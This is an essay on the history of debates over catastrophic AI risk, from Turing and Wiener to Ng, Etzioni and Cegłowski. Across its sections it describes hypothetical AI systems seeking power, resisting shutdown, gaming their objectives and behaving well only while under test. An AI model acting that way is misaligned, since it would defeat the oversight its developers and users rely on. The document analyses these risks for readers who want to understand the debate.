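# How AI safety advocates and the researchers who build AI argue about catastrophic risk: the objections, the replies and their history

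## The argument under dispute and how a conversation tree works

People have argued since the 1950s about whether very capable machines could cause a catastrophe. Today the argument is mostly between capabilities researchers and safety advocates. Capabilities researchers make AI systems more capable, for example by designing training methods or building larger models. Safety advocates believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe (human extinction, a lasting loss of human control, or a very large number of deaths) and that this risk should change what people build or how they build it.

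Many AI safety advocates are also researchers who build AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever helped to invent the methods behind current AI, and all three signed a 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls them the three most cited living scientists in the field. MIRI's research leaders are near one end of opinion, putting the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively. Hinton has at different times suggested 10 per cent within twenty years and more than 50 per cent. People who call themselves worried can therefore disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with sceptics.

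### The five steps

The claim they dispute is that very capable AI, built by ordinary methods without special precautions, would probably pursue aims that harm people. This is the danger-by-default argument. It concerns what happens by default, so someone can accept it and still expect things to go well because the precautions will work. Most versions come down to five steps:

1. People will build AI more capable than themselves.
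2. That AI will pursue goals.
3. Without special work, its goals will not match human interests.
4. Most goals give an AI a reason to gain power and to avoid shutdown.
5. People will not correct the error in time.

For the first step, MIRI argues that human ability is not an upper limit. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and in three days the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game of Go to beating any human. Go, however, has exact rules and automatic scoring, unlike most of what people do in the world. The argument also works with a weaker premise. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) requires only that AI outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that it plan with a fair understanding of what it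 would gain from power.

For the second step, MIRI counts an AI as pursuing a goal if it keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term result, whether or not it has feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish does this within its game, finding another plan when its opponent blocks the first. MIRI argues that any system able to finish a long project with many obstacles must work in much the same way. Carlsmith is less sure, and leaves a 20 per cent chance that there will be no strong incentive to build such planners, perhaps because collections of narrow systems can do the work.

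Step three needs two definitions. An *objective* is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase or reduce; engineers also call it a reward or loss function. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Developers choose the objective, but a system can score well on it without doing what they wanted. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sound objective. One agent learned to open chests with keys in surroundings where keys were scarce. Once keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

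Writers define misalignment differently. Some mean goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, while Carlsmith means unintended behaviour that comes from a fault in the system's objectives. Thorstad points out that on a loose definition, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Step three is easy to establish on that definition, but such slight misalignment threatens nobody. The rest of the argument requires a mismatch so large that the AI would accept the ruin of humanity to achieve its goals.

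The fourth step is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate aims. In MIRI's example, an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill will do worse at it if somebody turns the AI off, so shutdown becomes an obstacle, like a wall. Researchers fought over a formal version of this claim in 2019. Thorstad finds two gaps in the step. An agent may not seek power even if power would be useful to it, and an agent that seeks some power may not seek enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it.

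This is a good objection, but it leads back to step three. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because he also cares about other people and the rule of law, and according to step three, nobody yet knows how to reliably make an AI care about such things. The dispute about power-seeking is largely about how bad the mismatch between AI and human goals will be.

The last step concerns *oversight*: people, or other AI systems, checking what an AI does and stopping it when necessary. Carlsmith grants that early failures might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents cut the use of nuclear power. But he also points to competition between developers, the possibility that abilities grow too fast for anyone to learn from mistakes, and systems that behave well until they can gain by misbehaving. MIRI compares testing such a system to giving a candidate power in a board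 game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse high office.

### Objections and replies as a tree

A conversation tree is a prepared map of a discussion. The root is a claim, the branches are the objections people raise to it, and each objection has a reply, followed by the counter-replies to that reply. Few published examples have every level. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts objections into five families (it won't happen, it couldn't take over, it wouldn't want to, we will solve the problem, it would be a good thing) and subdivides each several times, but it supplies no replies. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, instead listed ten arguments for existential risk in numbered premises, with a few counterarguments under each. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by Nate Soares of MIRI, covers a single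 report in depth and prints his criticisms with Carlsmith's answers inline. By 2023 advocates had also built an interactive guide to the common objections.

In one example branch, the claim is step three of the argument. Thorstad objects that the famous examples come from very simple systems, whereas a language model understands what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. The advocate's reply, from MIRI's essay, is that a system can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having the values its answers express. Thorstad's counter-reply would be that broad training leaves less room for badly wrong goals, and that no known case of a mislearned goal is nearly as severe as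 the argument requires. By this point the two sides are asking what evidence could distinguish a system that has good values from one that only knows what they are, a question that was hardly apparent in the first objection.

A conversation tree is mainly used to find a person's *crux*, a point that would change their conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Two people may both say they are not worried, one because they think powerful AI is a century away and the other because they think it will only ever be a tool. A reply to one of these objections doesn't answer the other. The table lists the main objections by the step of the argument they dispute.

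| Step attacked | Objection | What the objector holds | Usual first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More capable AI | "It is too far off" | Such AI is many decades away, or impossible | Nobody can date it with confidence, and the safety work may take just as long |
| 2. Goals | "It is only a tool" | AI will answer when asked and have no goals that it acts on | Buyers want systems that finish long tasks alone, and that takes persistence towards a goal |
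| 3. Mismatch | "We choose the objective" | Developers decide what a system is for | They choose what training rewards, which may differ from what the system learns |
| 4. Power and shutdown | "We can switch it off" | A machine has no wish to survive, so it will not resist | It needs no such wish; it cannot finish its task once it is off |
| 5. No correction in time | "Testing will catch it" | Faults will show before release, or in small accidents | A capable system could behave well whenever it is under test |
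| None: the objection is to acting on the risk | "We should not slow down" | Even if the danger is real, a pause or new rules would do more harm than good | Depends on the measure proposed |

"We can switch it off" can be an objection to step four or step five. Someone who thinks the machine will not resist denies step four, while someone who expects it to resist and lose accepts step four but denies step five, and so needs a different answer. The objector in the last row may accept all five steps.

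One family of objections in the taxonomy has no row because it disputes that losing control to AI would be bad, which the five steps assume. Carlsmith made this assumption a sixth premise and gave it a probability of 95 per cent.

### What happens when the steps are multiplied

Suppose someone gives each of the five steps a probability of 0.9. Each probability must assume that the earlier steps hold. Multiplying the five gives a 0.59 chance that they all hold. Someone who gives each step 0.6 gets 0.08. The second person's estimate for the conclusion is more than seven times lower, even though this person also thinks every step is more likely than not, and both people may be reasonable about each step.

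An advocate who fully convinces the second person of one step, raising its probability from 0.6 to 1, raises the total only to 0.13. An objector has an easier job, because lowering the first person's probability for any single step to 0.05 cuts the total from 0.59 to 0.03. This fits the remark in *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* that many sceptics rest their view on one sub-issue.

Real estimates behave the same way. Carlsmith gave his six premises 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent for a catastrophe by 2070. Low-end and high-end figures for the same premises gave about 1 per cent and about 40 per cent. A year later he put his overall estimate above 10 per cent. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, then asked superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, to estimate the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is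 power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that they gave 80, 90 and 58 per cent for the first three, all higher than his figures, and 25, 5 and 40 per cent for the last three, all much lower. They were more pessimistic than he was about building an aligned system and far more optimistic about containing a bad one, a difference that can't be seen by comparing their overall figure of 1 per cent with his 5.

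Some advocates distrust the whole method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, criticised it in a 2016 post, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, given him a 50 per cent chance of clearing each, and put his overall chance at 2 per cent. Once Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance, while prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. Yudkowsky blamed three habits for such errors. People do not revise their picture of the world enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely.

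Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, made the same criticism of a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, whose five stages had led to a 2.6 per cent chance of catastrophe. To show that the same method can also raise the estimated risk, Harms split humanity's survival into a hundred separate years and gave each a modest-sounding 99 per cent chance, which left a 63 per cent chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone. Splitting an outcome into stages lowers its estimated probability whichever outcome is split, so sceptics can object to it as fairly as advocates can.

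The reply is that refusing to split the argument into premises can also mislead. Carlsmith grants that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false, which makes his figure a lower bound, but he notes that using only one or two premises can hide how much has to go wrong. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak test, as he partly admits, because he already had the longer version in mind. The superforecasters' estimates provide a slightly better test. Their median answers for the separate premises multiply to about 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the overall figure they gave. Yudkowsky would predict a gap in this direction, but it does not prove a bias, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each person's own product. It is sensible to make the estimate both ways and explain the difference, and the superforecasters'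 survey asked them to compare the two.

### Why advocates rehearse

Advocates practise these exchanges partly to learn what listeners believe. AI Impacts published its ten arguments with a poll under each asking whether readers found it compelling. Others want to find errors in their own case. The host of a session for machine-learning researchers published the outline as *What I talk about when I talk about AI x-risk* and asked what it got right and wrong, then added a note admitting a failure to separate claims from the arguments for them. The distinction matters in a conversation tree because refuting one argument for a claim may leave other arguments for it intact.

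Advocates also want to persuade. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Preparing for "The Talk" with AI projects*, expects that some project will have to choose between deploying a dangerous system and holding back, and that most people in that discussion will know or care too little about the risk. He wants advocates to be ready for it. *So where's this AI thing going*, a 2026 introduction with a question list, invites comment on its communication strategy, which it calls "bitter medicine with just a little sugar".

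These aims can conflict. Someone preparing to persuade has a reason to collect objections that are easy to answer, but practising on those reveals no errors. One reader told AI Impacts that its counterarguments were so poor that its researchers could not have been talking to good critics. Someone skilled at replying may also listen less carefully. For example, a researcher might say "we can switch it off", meaning that monitoring will catch trouble early. If the advocate gives the practised answer about machines and survival, the researcher may have no reply but still trust the monitoring.

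## 1950 to 2013: "Machines only do what we tell them" and the first lists of objections

The habit of answering objections from a numbered list goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which discussed whether machines could think but hardly considered whether they would be dangerous. Turing replaced the vague question of whether machines could think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then listed nine objections to the idea that machines could think and replied to each. His friend Robin Gandy, also a mathematical logician, said Turing meant the paper less as philosophy than as propaganda.

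Some of the nine objections now look odd. One was that telepathy could spoil the test. Turing thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and suggested using a telepathy-proof room. Other objections are still familiar. Some critics said that mathematical logic limits what any machine can answer, and Turing replied that nobody had proved human minds free of such limits. Others said that a machine would never be kind, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which did one narrow job and had very little storage.

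Only one of the nine objections Turing listed comes near the question of danger. He called it the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences and so we should hope they are impossible. He judged it too weak to need refuting and offered consolation instead. The objection gives no reason to think such machines are impossible, but Turing did not ask whether the consequences would be dreadful.

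Ada Lovelace made the objection that lasted longest. In 1843 she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, could originate nothing and do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because someone can know a set of instructions without having worked out what follows from them. He had put a short program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones.

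He also proposed to build an adult intelligence by teaching a simple "child machine". A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal less likely, which is the basic idea of modern reinforcement learning. He expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and wrote that if he had, he would not have taken such pains to point out the fallacies in opposing ones. Rebutting an objection to a claim removes a reason to doubt it without giving a reason to believe it. Sixty years later, safety advocates heard the same complaint about their own lists of objections and replies.

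### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

By 1960 people were also using Lovelace's point to dismiss warnings about machines. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), attacked the belief that since nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, they can always step in and change what it is doing. He made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in the journal *Science*.

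Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that chose moves by weighting features of the board, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. From time to time it stopped playing and searched the record of past games for the weights that best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer, and Wiener concluded that it had escaped the programmer's complete control.

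Speed made the problem worse. People might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps not before it had finished acting. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Likewise, an operator can have a working off switch and not know until too late that he should use it.

Wiener also worried about the purpose a machine is given. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons would have to train on war games, because humanity would not survive enough real wars to teach it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Wiener wrote that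 people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better make certain that the aim they have given it is the one they "really desire". This is an early statement of step three of the danger-by-default argument.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the machine learning pioneer whom the checkers program had beaten, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. He said any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by rules the programmer also wrote. To believe otherwise, he argued, one must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

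### Testing Samuel's answer on machines that learn

"It does only what its programmers told it to do" can mean that everything a machine does follows from its code and data. In this sense Samuel was right about his own program, and would be right about any AI system since. But a machine can follow its code exactly and still bankrupt its owner, as the bottle factory does.

The sentence can also mean that programmers know what the machine will do, and Samuel's experiments refute that. In 1959 he reported that a computer could learn to beat its programmer at checkers after 8 or 10 hours of play. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but had not specified how much each mattered or whether it was good or bad. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, which he finished in 1963, Wiener granted that the designer had in one sense built in all this unexpected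 intelligence, but argued that if Samuel had foreseen the program's new habits, he should have had no difficulty beating it.

Samuel's program showed that a designer can fail to foresee what a learning machine will do, but not that such a machine would outperform people in general. Samuel was no expert at checkers, and with some instruction and practice he could beat the program again. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a monumental achievement that never lived up to its billing.

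Samuel's claim is strongest if it means that a machine's aims are its programmer's aims. His checkers program always scored having more pieces than its opponent as good. He noted that reversing the sign of that term would make the program play "give-away" checkers, and learning could then only make it better at giving pieces away. So the programmer does set the aim, as Samuel said, but if he sets it wrongly, learning makes the machine better at the wrong thing, as Wiener feared.

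Samuel ran into a harmless case himself. When his checkers program had two kings against one, it looked ahead and found that every available move still led to a win, so it had no basis for choosing the move that would finish the game. Samuel wanted it to win soon but had only told it to prefer winning positions. He fixed this by slightly lowering a position's score for each extra move the win would need. Several early attempts at machine learning failed for lack of such a correction.

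He had also written the list of features himself, an advantage that later developers gave up. He described an alternative, the "neural-net approach", in which rewards and punishments shape a randomly connected network. He expected it to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but set it aside because nobody could yet build networks of a useful size. Today's most capable AI comes from that approach. Its developers choose the network's design, the training data and the objective, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished system acts. The agent that learned to collect keys when its developers wanted it to open chests had a goal that no programmer intended. Someone could still say, correctly, that it derived the goal by rules the programmer wrote, since people wrote the training procedure, but knowing this no longer helps anyone predict what the system will aim at.

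Wiener's warning does not depend on a machine having a will, so Samuel does not refute it by denying that machines have one. Samuel even concedes something to the other side with his phrase "subsidiary intentions". If a machine can derive intermediate aims from the aim it was given, staying switched on could be one of them, a point researchers argued over in 2019.

Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified", because computers had done so much good. He also thought that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. That is fair about responsibility, but a badly chosen purpose does the same damage whoever is to blame. The good that computers had done over two decades was also weak evidence about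 machines that learn, because nearly all of those computers ran instructions that people had written out in detail.

### Sotala's 14 answers

Wiener and Samuel had each answered one opponent. By the 2000s, members of a small online community discussing AI risk kept encountering the same objections. Sotala (2007) collected them, with replies, in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*. "Friendly AI" was the community's name for AI that would reliably care about human interests.

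Several entries are early forms of objections in the table in the previous section. One is "it's too early", to which Sotala replied that a habit of caution takes decades to grow, and that Chernobyl's designers and operators had lacked one. Another is that hostile AI is a human fantasy. He replied that an AI could do harm out of indifference, just as people who burn down a forest to build houses do not hate the animals in it. A third is "development will be gradual", to which he replied that an AI could copy itself, run on more hardware or improve its own code much faster than society could adapt.

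At least four of the 14 objections cast no doubt on the danger. One is that a superintelligence would rewrite itself to remove human tampering, so Friendly AI is impossible. Others concern why such a machine would care about people, what "friendliness" means, and what happens if the AI misinterprets its goals. People who raise these points may be more pessimistic than the advocate. Sotala replies to the first that being able to do something is no reason to do it. Parents did not choose to love their children, yet they have no wish to remove that love. This shows that a mind could keep the values its makers gave it, but not how to give it the right ones. He says little about misinterpreted goals beyond calling them a technical problem that somebody must solve.

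In 2022 Sotala added a notice calling the list pretty outdated. The list's case that AI might come soon relies on brain scanning, simulated evolution and molecular nanotechnology, none of which produced today's systems. But it also quotes a warning from Yudkowsky that neural networks are opaque, and that the field might end up with powerful, mature techniques unsuited to building safe AI. Neural networks did become the dominant technique, and they are still largely opaque. The two sides now dispute whether they are unsuited to building safe AI.

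### Goertzel's demand and Kruel's questions

In October 2010 Ben Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He was trying to build AGI and had worked with Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013). The idea was that anyone who built advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. Goertzel objected that he could not find anywhere its supporters had set out the argument clearly enough for anyone to check it, though he did not rule the idea out.

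So he reconstructed it himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift away from them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it may improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it.
4. If that happens to a system without provably safe goals, it will probably not respect people's right to exist.

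Goertzel accepted the first point but thought it irrelevant, since nobody planned to pick a mind at random. He doubted the second because human values have changed greatly over history without collapsing. He thought very fast self-improvement was possible but unlikely before a system had plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He proposed building simple AGI systems, at about the level of a toddler, and studying them to learn about their ethics.

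An advocate can reply that training is also a kind of selection among minds, because it keeps whatever scores well, and that good behaviour in a toddler-level system may not last in a stronger one. But Goertzel was right that readers could not check an argument scattered across years of essays and replies. Carlsmith's 2021 report, which gives a probability for each premise, is much closer to what Goertzel asked for.

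From 2011 Alexander Kruel, a blogger and persistent critic of the institute, emailed a fixed set of questions to people in AI and related fields and posted their answers on the forum LessWrong. He asked when machines would reach roughly human level, how quickly such a machine might then improve itself, how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction, and whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before building it. AI Impacts later counted 37 interviews. Among people who gave full numerical answers, the median respondent put a 10 per cent chance on human-level AI by 2025, 50 per cent by 2035 and 90 per cent by 2070. Most seemed to find extinction implausible.

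Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely extinction was soon after human-level AI, he said maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50, and that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. He thought awareness of the risk was too low, but worried that panic among companies and governments might lead to an arms race. Michael Littman, who studies reinforcement learning, put the chance of extinction close to zero and thought that if society collapsed, human stupidity would be the cause. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, thought that attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist were doomed, because once a workable method for building AI was public, people would give the machines many different goals.

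Kruel chose whom to write to and only some replied, so the answers are weak evidence of what the field as a whole thought. But they show that researchers with similar expertise could disagree completely, and that their reasons differed too. Schmidhuber rejected the institute's plan but did not think the future was any safer, so a reply to Littman's objections would not have answered his.

### Tools instead of agents

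In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, explaining why he would not recommend donating to the institute. One of his main objections was that it had ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. Tools and agents both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but an agent carries out the action, while a tool reports it to a person along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, plans routes far better than a person can, but it only displays the route and lets the driver decide. Karnofsky thought developers would probably build powerful tools before powerful agents, and could use the tools to study how to make agents safe.

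Good (1962), a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, had already imagined "futuristic oracles". He wanted there to be eventually just one, under the control of the United Nations. He joked that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably hold a summit and decide to connect themselves together, so the oracles in his joke were making decisions and no longer just giving advice.

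Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that a very capable tool might not be safe even if it never acted. A driver can check a route because little about it matters except time and distance. A plan to cure cancer would have far too many consequences to list, so the program would have to choose which ones to mention. To choose well, it would need to know what people care about, which is the problem the tool was supposed to avoid. Karnofsky's side can answer that a person who reads a plan before anything happens still has a chance to catch a mistake, which is better than no check. Both arguments seem right, but the check helps less the further the plan exceeds what its reader can understand.

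Other advocates argued that people would turn useful tools into agents. Sotala's 2007 list had already made this argument against the suggestion that AIs could be "pure advisors". If one company waits for its managers to approve each recommendation and a competitor lets its AI act, he argued, the competitor will react much faster, so both will be tempted to remove the human step. The writer Gwern Branwen developed the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents can also become more intelligent than tools, because an AI that chooses which data to look at, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will learn more than one that only uses what it is given. The conversion is also easy under Karnofsky's own definitions, because his tool and agent begin with the same calculation and differ only in what happens afterwards.

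Developers first released language models mainly as tools that answered questions, then trained them to write and run code, operate computers and work through long tasks. Karnofsky had expected roughly this order. Developers made the change because customers wanted finished work more than advice, an incentive Sotala and Gwern had correctly predicted. By 2026 AI agents were in wide use. The forecast that AI would only ever be a tool was wrong, although surveys find that many experts still think of AI as a tool.

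The spread of agents does not settle whether Karnofsky was right that tools are safer. If he was, their spread is a reason to worry more, and the argument shifts from what engineers could build to what competitors would agree not to build. Wide use also does not show that agents have dangerous aims of their own. Most work on tasks that their users set, and an agent can work on a task for a day without pursuing any goal after it is finished. Many products also let the user approve each action, which keeps part of Karnofsky's design. But approving every action takes time that the user hoped to save, so people have a reason to switch the approvals off.

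## 2014 to 2018: "It is too far away to worry about"

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, in which he made a version of the danger-by-default argument where a machine at about human level might improve itself very quickly. Regular readers of LessWrong already knew most of this, but the book became a bestseller, and by the spring of 2015 Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all expressed concern about AI. Journalists began to ask the people building AI about these concerns.

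AI researchers worked in a booming field. Attendance at NIPS, the main conference for deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), almost doubled in a year to nearly 4,000, as Krakovna reported in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). Some researchers resented hearing about AI's dangers from outsiders. The Marginal Revolution blog post *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and quoted several people who were. One of them, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, said the dystopian view confused intelligence with autonomy, which is a version of the "it is only a tool" objection. But the best-known reply of the period was that the danger was too far away to worry about.

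### Ng's comparison with Mars

Andrew Ng told a conference in March 2016 that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Fortune, 2016). Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu and one of the best-known researchers in deep learning. He had explained in an interview for Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* that overpopulation might become a serious problem once people have colonised Mars, but that it isn't productive to work on it now.

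Ng claimed both that dangerous AI is very far off, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away, and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Either claim could be true without the other. Astronomers can usefully track an asteroid that will not arrive for three centuries, and doctors may not know where to start on a disease that is already spreading.

His evidence for the first claim was the state of the technology. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, a written version of the comparison, Ng noted that nearly all the economic value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. A program that learns to recognise faces this way has no plans. Ng also told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that talk of evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of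 lost jobs. He didn't object to others setting up committees on killer robots, but he didn't want to sit on one.

Many advocates accepted that AI might be distant. Two of them wrote in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted to start work anyway, because it might need several decades of research and coordination, as climate change does. On this view, the date matters only relative to how long the work will take. If AI is 60 years away and the work takes 50, it has to start within 10 years. The hundreds of years Ng mentioned would leave plenty of time, but he also said that he did not know the figure. Someone who can't choose between 30 years and 300 has to plan partly for 30.

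Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected to the comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, because companies were spending billions to make AI more capable and nobody was doing the same to overcrowd Mars. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. This is a good answer to someone who calls the problem silly, but it does not show that useful work was possible in 2016. Ng had a reasonable case on that point. In the 2007 list, Sotala had expected AI to come from brain scanning or simulated evolution, and precautions designed for such systems might have been little use for neural networks. To refute Ng's second claim, advocates needed to name problems that a machine-learning researcher could start on straight away.

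### Etzioni's poll and two readings of it

In 2016 Etzioni sought experts' views on when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. The survey contained Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never.

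Etzioni combined the last two groups and found that more than 92 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence was at least 25 years away, which he called beyond the foreseeable horizon. In an article in *MIT Technology Review* that September, he concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

The same magazine printed a reply from Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was worried. Grouping the answers differently, they found that three quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive at some point, so the headline could just as well have said that most experts thought it inevitable. Bostrom had written that his argument did not require a breakthrough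 to be close, and he thought the experts in his own surveys put too little weight on late dates.

They also recalled that on 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later. This is a warning against confident denials by experts, but it is one hand-picked case, and many technologies that experts called impossible have remained so.

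Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll could not support Etzioni's conclusion, but their own figure has weaknesses too. They cited an earlier poll by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, in which more than half of the respondents among the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This figure combines moderately bad outcomes with catastrophic ones, and fewer than a third of all the people Müller and Bostrom approached replied. Etzioni answered in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and left time to settle their remaining differences.

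A larger survey in 2016 asked machine-learning researchers separately about the timing and the risks of advanced AI. It defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this within 45 years. Yet *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 48 per cent wanted society to give research on minimising AI's risks a higher priority, while only 12 per cent wanted it to have a lower one. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 per cent chance. Many researchers evidently thought that such AI was decades away and that people should start preparing for it.

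### Cegłowski and the outside view

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk in 2016 called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, in which he used two kinds of argument. Inside-view arguments are about the substance of a claim, such as how a machine could redesign its own software. Outside-view arguments set the substance aside and rely on what sort of people make such claims and how often similar claims have come true. For example, someone who hears that UFOs are about to land can reject the claim on the outside view without knowing anything about spacecraft.

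MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from January 2017, lists 11 arguments of each kind and replies to them. Several of the inside-view arguments are jokes with a serious point. Cegłowski argued that greater intelligence does not guarantee victory, because emus outmanoeuvred the Australian army when it tried to shoot large numbers of them in the 1930s. MIRI replied that the cleverer side gains from repeated encounters, as people did with rats, which they once fought with clubs and cats and now control with traps, poison and birth control. Cegłowski also described a brilliant roommate who did nothing but smoke and play *World of Warcraft*, and suggested that a superintelligence might be just as unambitious. MIRI granted that an AI with limited ambitions would be safer, but argued that developers don't know how to specify one and that nobody makes money from building a lazy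 machine.

One of Cegłowski's objections makes the danger look worse. He argued that programmers who can't build a secure webcam have no chance of writing flawless ethics into a machine that rewrites itself. MIRI agreed, and took this as a reason to give early systems limited tasks and make them tolerant of mistakes.

The outside-view arguments are harder to answer. Cegłowski compared believers in superintelligence to members of past movements that expected the world to be transformed within their lifetimes. Nearly all of those movements were wrong, and some of their members ruined themselves. MIRI replied that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. MIRI thought that a strange-sounding claim deserves suspicion at first, but that its strangeness should count for little once a person has heard the arguments.

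That works for someone who can judge the arguments. A listener who can't tell a sound argument about AI from a merely clever one has good reason to keep relying on the record, and in 2017 the record of AI forecasts was poor. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would do any work a person could do. But the outside view depends heavily on which past cases one compares with, and Cegłowski's talk gave no rule for choosing them. Warnings about AI look foolish when compared with those of doomsday movements, but sensible when compared with those of the physicists who warned about nuclear weapons in the 1930s.

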